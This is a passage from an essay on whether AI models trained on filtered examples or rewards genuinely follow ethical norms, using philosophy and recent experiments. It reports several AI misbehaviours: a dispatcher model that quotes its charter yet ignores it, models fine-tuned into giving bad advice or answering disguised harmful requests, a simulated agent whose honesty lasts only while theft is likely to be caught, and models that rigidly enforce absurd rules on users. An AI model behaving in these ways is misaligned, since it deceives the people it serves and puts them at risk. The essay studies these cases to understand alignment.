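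After training on the bad examples, the model with the rewarded traits lost 0.31 and 0.21 points out of 1 on two health tests, not much less than the 0.35 and 0.30 lost by a comparison model. The difference was much larger on three broader tests of conduct outside medicine, where the model with the rewarded traits lost an average of about 0.10 points and the comparison model 0.36. So the model with the rewarded traits still learned to give bad advice, but the rest of its behaviour was damaged far less than the comparison model's.

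The comparison model had not been through this reinforcement learning, although Khursheed and colleagues cite the result as a comparison with an equally trained model. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long period of reinforcement learning might make a model's conduct harder to shift, and they call the evidence preliminary. Testing whether rewards make a norm more durable than examples do would require teaching the same norm both ways, to the same level, and then applying the same opposing training to both models.

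## Is conduct learned from selected examples ethical or only ethical in appearance?

The trading dispatcher sometimes quoted its charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway, so a model that can talk about a norm doesn't necessarily follow it. A model can also do what a norm requires for unrelated reasons. To judge whether learned conduct is ethical, it helps to distinguish between acting as a norm requires, acting that way because of the norm, and understanding what the norm is for.

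### Three drivers at a red light

Suppose Ann, Bilal and Carmen all stop at a red light. Ann stops because the car ahead of her stopped. Bilal stops because the light is red. Carmen stops because the light is red, and she also knows that traffic lights keep cars on crossing roads from hitting each other. All three conform to the norm, but it guides only Bilal and Carmen, and only Carmen understands its point.

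Nobody could tell the three apart from a recording of that stop. But if the car ahead runs the light, Ann will follow it, while Bilal and Carmen will stay stopped. If a power cut turns the lights off, Bilal will see no red and drive across, while Carmen will slow down and look. Waymo's early imitation model risked ending up like Ann, because it could have learned to stop when the car was already slowing rather than when there was a stop sign.

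Aristotle makes a similar distinction in *Nicomachean Ethics*. A person can produce something grammatical by chance or at another's suggestion, but he is a grammarian only if he produces it from his own knowledge of grammar.

Understanding a norm doesn't guarantee following it. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them. He notes that a person can know what is right and be disinclined to do it, or be terrible at moral reasoning and still tend to do the right thing.

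### Can anyone hold an imitator to account?

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that a machine acting among people needs explicit norms, stored in a form it can reason with. They criticize inverse reinforcement learning, but their argument applies at least as strongly to plain imitation, which doesn't even estimate what the demonstrators wanted.

The argument has three main premises. First, people judge an act by the agent's intentions and reasons, by the norms that apply, and by what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Second, a system trained only on behaviour has no separate record of these things that anyone could inspect or change. Third, a machine that shares a space with people must be able to explain itself and accept correction as it acts, or one mistake can lead to others.

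They illustrate this with a robot standing in a queue. The robot could explain its behaviour by giving its learned description of standing in line, by saying that it wants a ticket, or by saying how queues work. Only the last explanation mentions the norm. They write that a learner that has only observed the right behaviour "might know what to do, but not why to do it".

The premise about how people judge acts is convincing. One helper may call a nurse for a patient in pain, while another may hold the patient's hand. They behave differently but follow the same norm, which a learner could miss if it attended only to their behaviour.

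The premise that the system has no record of its reasons is less convincing now, because a language model trained on examples can state a norm, give reasons and answer questions about other circumstances. But people can't be confident that its explanation describes what produced the act. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models using a scale of moral development on which most adults reason at the fourth stage. The models' explanations clustered at stages five and six, yet some models gave these explanations for choices typical of much lower stages.

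Further examples can correct an imitator, as they did after training on insecure code, but the trainer then has to test whether the correction worked and what else it changed. An explicit norm is easier to correct because someone can edit the relevant line. Arnold and colleagues describe an agent on a small grid with two goal squares. A single line of logic forbids the easier goal, and the agent then learns to reach the other by reinforcement learning.

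Their remedy also allows learning from examples. They suggest that a program could infer explicit norms from observed conduct, and that an agent could then reason with those norms. They therefore object to leaving the learned norm implicit. Writing a norm down works best when it is as simple as avoiding one square. An agent given a norm such as "avoid harm" must still work out what counts as harm.

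### Any set of examples fits many rules

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more general doubt in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He describes a pupil who has learned to count up in twos. The pupil does this correctly as far as 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and believes he is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke developed the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) with an invented operation, "quus", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all their past sums fit both operations.

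The 900 clean drives also fit both "stop at red lights" and "stop at red lights until the end of 2030". Labelled violations, which solved the problem in Gold's game, don't help here, because any label given today fits both rules. A reward has the same problem, since it scores only a finite number of attempts in training. Even a written rule has this problem, because its readers learned the word "red" from a finite number of uses.

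The argument therefore isn't a special objection to learning from selected examples. If it showed that imitators can't learn norms, it would also show that children can't learn to add. But it does show that examples teach a norm only to a learner that tends to continue them as we would. Upbringing and correction by others help keep these tendencies similar among people. Others would soon correct a child who added as Wittgenstein's pupil does. A model that has finished training gets no such correction unless someone keeps testing it and acts on the results.

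### Practice before understanding

Aristotle offers the best-known defence of learning virtue through conduct. He says that we become just by doing just acts, as people become builders by building. He considers the objection that anyone who does just acts must already be just. He replies that a just act is one that a just person would do, but that to do it justly, the agent must also know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character.

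On this view, imitation can begin without understanding, provided the learner eventually meets the three conditions. A language model may meet the condition of knowledge, but the available experiments don't show whether it chooses acts for their own sake. Firmness is easier to test, and the results are poor. The character-trained models soon answered most disguised harmful requests once training rewarded them for it.

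Aristotle also gives only limited support to imitation as an engineer would practise it. He says that playing the lyre produces both good and bad players, which is why learners need teachers. He thinks education must also teach people to take pleasure and pain in the right things, and he calls punishment a kind of cure. This is more like combining examples with rewards than using examples alone. He also criticises people who discuss virtue without practising it, comparing them to patients who listen carefully to the doctor but ignore the instructions.

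Linda Zagzebski's *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017) gives examples an even larger role by using admirable people to define moral terms such as "virtue" and "right act". She argues that we can identify these people before we have a theory of what makes them good, much as people could identify water before anyone knew its chemical composition. Her view lends some support to filters that select good drivers instead of good drives. But the result depends on whom the trainer admires and for what, as with Tesla's five-star drivers. Someone who admires a person can also ask what that person would do in a new situation, whereas an imitator's training only makes the recorded acts more likely.

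### Learning without stated principles

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that people acquire most of their ethical competence without anyone teaching them principles. Infants watch the people around them, predict what will happen next and learn from their wrong predictions. They gradually come to understand what others want and believe, and what harms them. By the age of three or four, children in a range of cultures question rules from adults that they think are harmful or unfair, and can say why.

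Railton says that principles alone aren't enough for ethical conduct, because applying them already takes a great deal of understanding. Someone who knows that promises are binding still has to judge when circumstances have changed so much that a particular promise no longer is.

Railton supports this with informal polls of his students about runaway trolleys. About 80% would switch a trolley to a side track, where it would kill one worker instead of five. About 75% would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. An aversion to using physical force does not fully explain this reluctance, because 60–70% also would not beckon a man onto the track from a distance. Most students said they would trust a roommate less for pushing the man, but not for pulling the switch. Railton suggests that they were judging what kind of person would do such a thing, using knowledge they had never put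 into words.

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* replies to earlier work by Railton and others. It argues that even if sophisticated learning produces our moral intuitions, philosophers who rely on them still need to give reasons for trusting them. The same caution applies to a machine, because a good learning process can pick up a community's prejudices along with its ethics.

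Railton's children also learn from much more than selected examples. They see cruelty as well as kindness, act for themselves, and find out how other people respond. An imitator of selected examples misses much of the bad conduct, which the filter removes, and gets no responses to its own acts. Railton's argument therefore supports learning without stated principles more than learning from good examples alone. Large language models are closer to his children in one respect, since they learn in pretraining to predict a vast amount of text about both good and bad conduct.

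### Is it enough to learn what not to do?

A machine may not need to understand ethics to be safe. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah divides the problem of teaching values into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He expects ordinary AI research to keep making progress on the first, while catastrophe happens when a system doesn't know what not to do. If systems avoid catastrophic mistakes, people can keep improving them.

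Norms may also be easier to learn than values. People struggle to say what they value, but they learn their society's norms fairly well, and researchers can check whether a machine follows a familiar norm. An employer doesn't have to tell a cleaner not to break the vases on purpose, because both rely on norms that aren't in the contract. Humans would still choose society's goals, and machines that follow norms would help achieve them. Shah presents this as a way to avoid catastrophe, but doesn't claim that it would give machines human values.

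If he is right, a machine could be safe enough without Carmen's understanding, but it would still need more than Ann's conformity, because a copied habit can fail when its usual cue is missing. Bilal's kind of guidance might be enough in familiar conditions. But powerful AI could change society quickly, and norms would then have to change too. Shah thinks that a capable system with fixed norms would very likely find harmful plans that the norms don't cover. Some norms also require action, such as helping an injured person, and even standing still can do harm, as when a robot in a doorway blocks someone's escape.

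Learning what not to do also differs from imitation, because examples of good driving don't show which of the acts missing from them are forbidden. Shah's suggestions include methods that infer what people care about from the state of their surroundings. For example, a robot that sees a clean carpet might infer that it shouldn't walk across it in muddy shoes.

### Does a reward supply the right reason?

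An agent that avoids harm to protect its score doesn't seem to have the right reason either. Arnold and colleagues describe a simulated shop where an agent can buy or steal a trinket. The trinket is worth 60 points to the agent and costs 30, and getting caught stealing costs 100. If p is the chance of getting caught, and we ignore a small penalty for time spent in the shop, the two options are worth

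buying: 60 − 30 = 30

stealing: 60 − 100p

Stealing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 30%. At p = 50%, an agent that maximises this reward pays for the trinket every time and looks honest. If the shop dismisses its guard and p falls to 10%, further training will teach the same agent to steal, because its honesty depended on the risk of punishment.

As with the red light, the designers could penalise theft whether or not anyone notices it. The agent would then have no incentive to steal when nobody is looking, but it could still avoid stealing only because of the penalty, without any regard for the shopkeeper.

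An agent trained on rewards doesn't necessarily act for the sake of reward, though. The score changes the agent during training, and after release there may be no score. The agent might have learned to pursue high scores, to avoid theft as such, or to respond to some feature that happened to accompany theft in training. Imitation leaves a similar range of possibilities, so knowing which method an engineer used isn't enough to tell us why the agent behaves well. Lazar leaves open whether moral reasoning learned by reinforcement counts as the right kind of moral knowledge.

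### Tests that could tell the readings apart

Whether a norm guides an agent depends partly on what the agent would do in other circumstances, which experimenters can test. They need cases where imitating the surface features of the training examples would lead to different conduct than following the norm, such as when the car ahead of Ann runs a red light.

A paper in *Nature* by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities proposes tests of this kind. As the UAB Reporter (2026) describes it, testers should vary both details that matter morally and details that don't. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when it is part of planning a surprise party, so a model guided by the norm should judge the two cases differently. Its judgment shouldn't depend on whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. The researchers also want new cases that can't have appeared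 in training text, including one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The labels are morally irrelevant, so the answers must have depended partly on how the question was presented.

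Other tests try to measure understanding. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise tests that point out the morally relevant facts in advance. One of the five abilities they measure is noticing missing information. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) challenges each step of a model's moral argument, on the theory that a model merely copying moral reasoning should be unable to defend it. This reasonably tests whether a model can defend its reasons, but a persuasive model might pass while acting on quite different reasons, and a decent person who argues badly might fail.

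There is evidence that models can identify many of the reasons that bear on a moral question. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write marking schemes for analyses of moral dilemmas, as philosophers had done. Schemes by three leading models covered 84–89% of the content of the philosophers' schemes. When the same models simply answered the dilemmas, they scored only 68–72% on the philosophers' schemes. But a scheme by a model with just 3 billion parameters also covered 81%, which suggests that listing plausible considerations is fairly easy. These results also don't show whether the models act on those considerations.

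Unjust or absurd rules are a particularly useful test because following their wording conflicts with the purpose of having rules. Lazar reports that models trained to obey their own rules also tend to insist that users obey the rules they face, even when those rules are absurd, unjust or illegitimate. The models resemble Bilal in this respect and do worse than Railton's three-year-olds. But rewarding a model for breaking any rule it considers pointless would be dangerous, because its judgement may be wrong. A safer response is for the model to object openly and leave the decision to people, as in Anthropic's most effective training examples.

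Passing all these tests would not prove that a model understands ethics, because many different rules could produce the same results on any finite set of tests. But each well-chosen case can rule out a particular shortcut, such as following the car ahead.

### Who chooses the examples?

Even if the model passes and the norm really does guide it, somebody chose that norm. The company applied a standard of good driving when it removed 100 drives. People who see only the other 900 may not realise that anyone made a decision, let alone be able to object to it. If the filter also removed every driver who stopped to let pedestrians cross between junctions, the remaining drives wouldn't reveal that choice. Arnold and colleagues say that any attempt to teach machines ethics has to address who trains the system and with what material.

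A written rule or reward gives critics something definite to dispute. If the company publishes its deduction of 1,000 points for a crash, residents can argue that it should be higher, or ask why there is no deduction for passing too close to a cyclist. This advantage depends on publication, because a secret reward is as hard to dispute as a secret filter.

People can read a published reward without learning what choices went into it. For example, a penalty of 1,000 points doesn't show who proposed the figure or whose injuries they had in mind. Even less is visible in a reward model fitted to people's comparisons, where the hidden choices include who was picked to judge and what instructions they were given. Lazar adds that any set of written prescriptions for AI agents will be incomplete and ambiguous, so whoever interprets them also helps to set the standard.

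Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' marking schemes were not general enough to accept different reasonable answers, as the benchmark required. Rewriting those schemes raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Anyone could read the original criteria, but this choice stayed hidden until a careful audit showed that acceptable answers were losing marks.

Choosing experts as judges doesn't remove the problem of authority. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) criticises tests that compare models with a human standard, because a single standard doesn't suit societies where people hold different values. The *Nature* paper also suggests that the world may need tests designed for different cultures. Some disagreements will remain even if every selector is honest and careful.

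A company can make a filter nearly as open to criticism as a reward by publishing the selection rule and the instructions to reviewers, keeping the rejected examples, and letting outsiders inspect a random sample of them with personal details removed. The rejected drives are especially important because a cyclist can't tell from the 900 that remain whether the company rejected drives for close passes.
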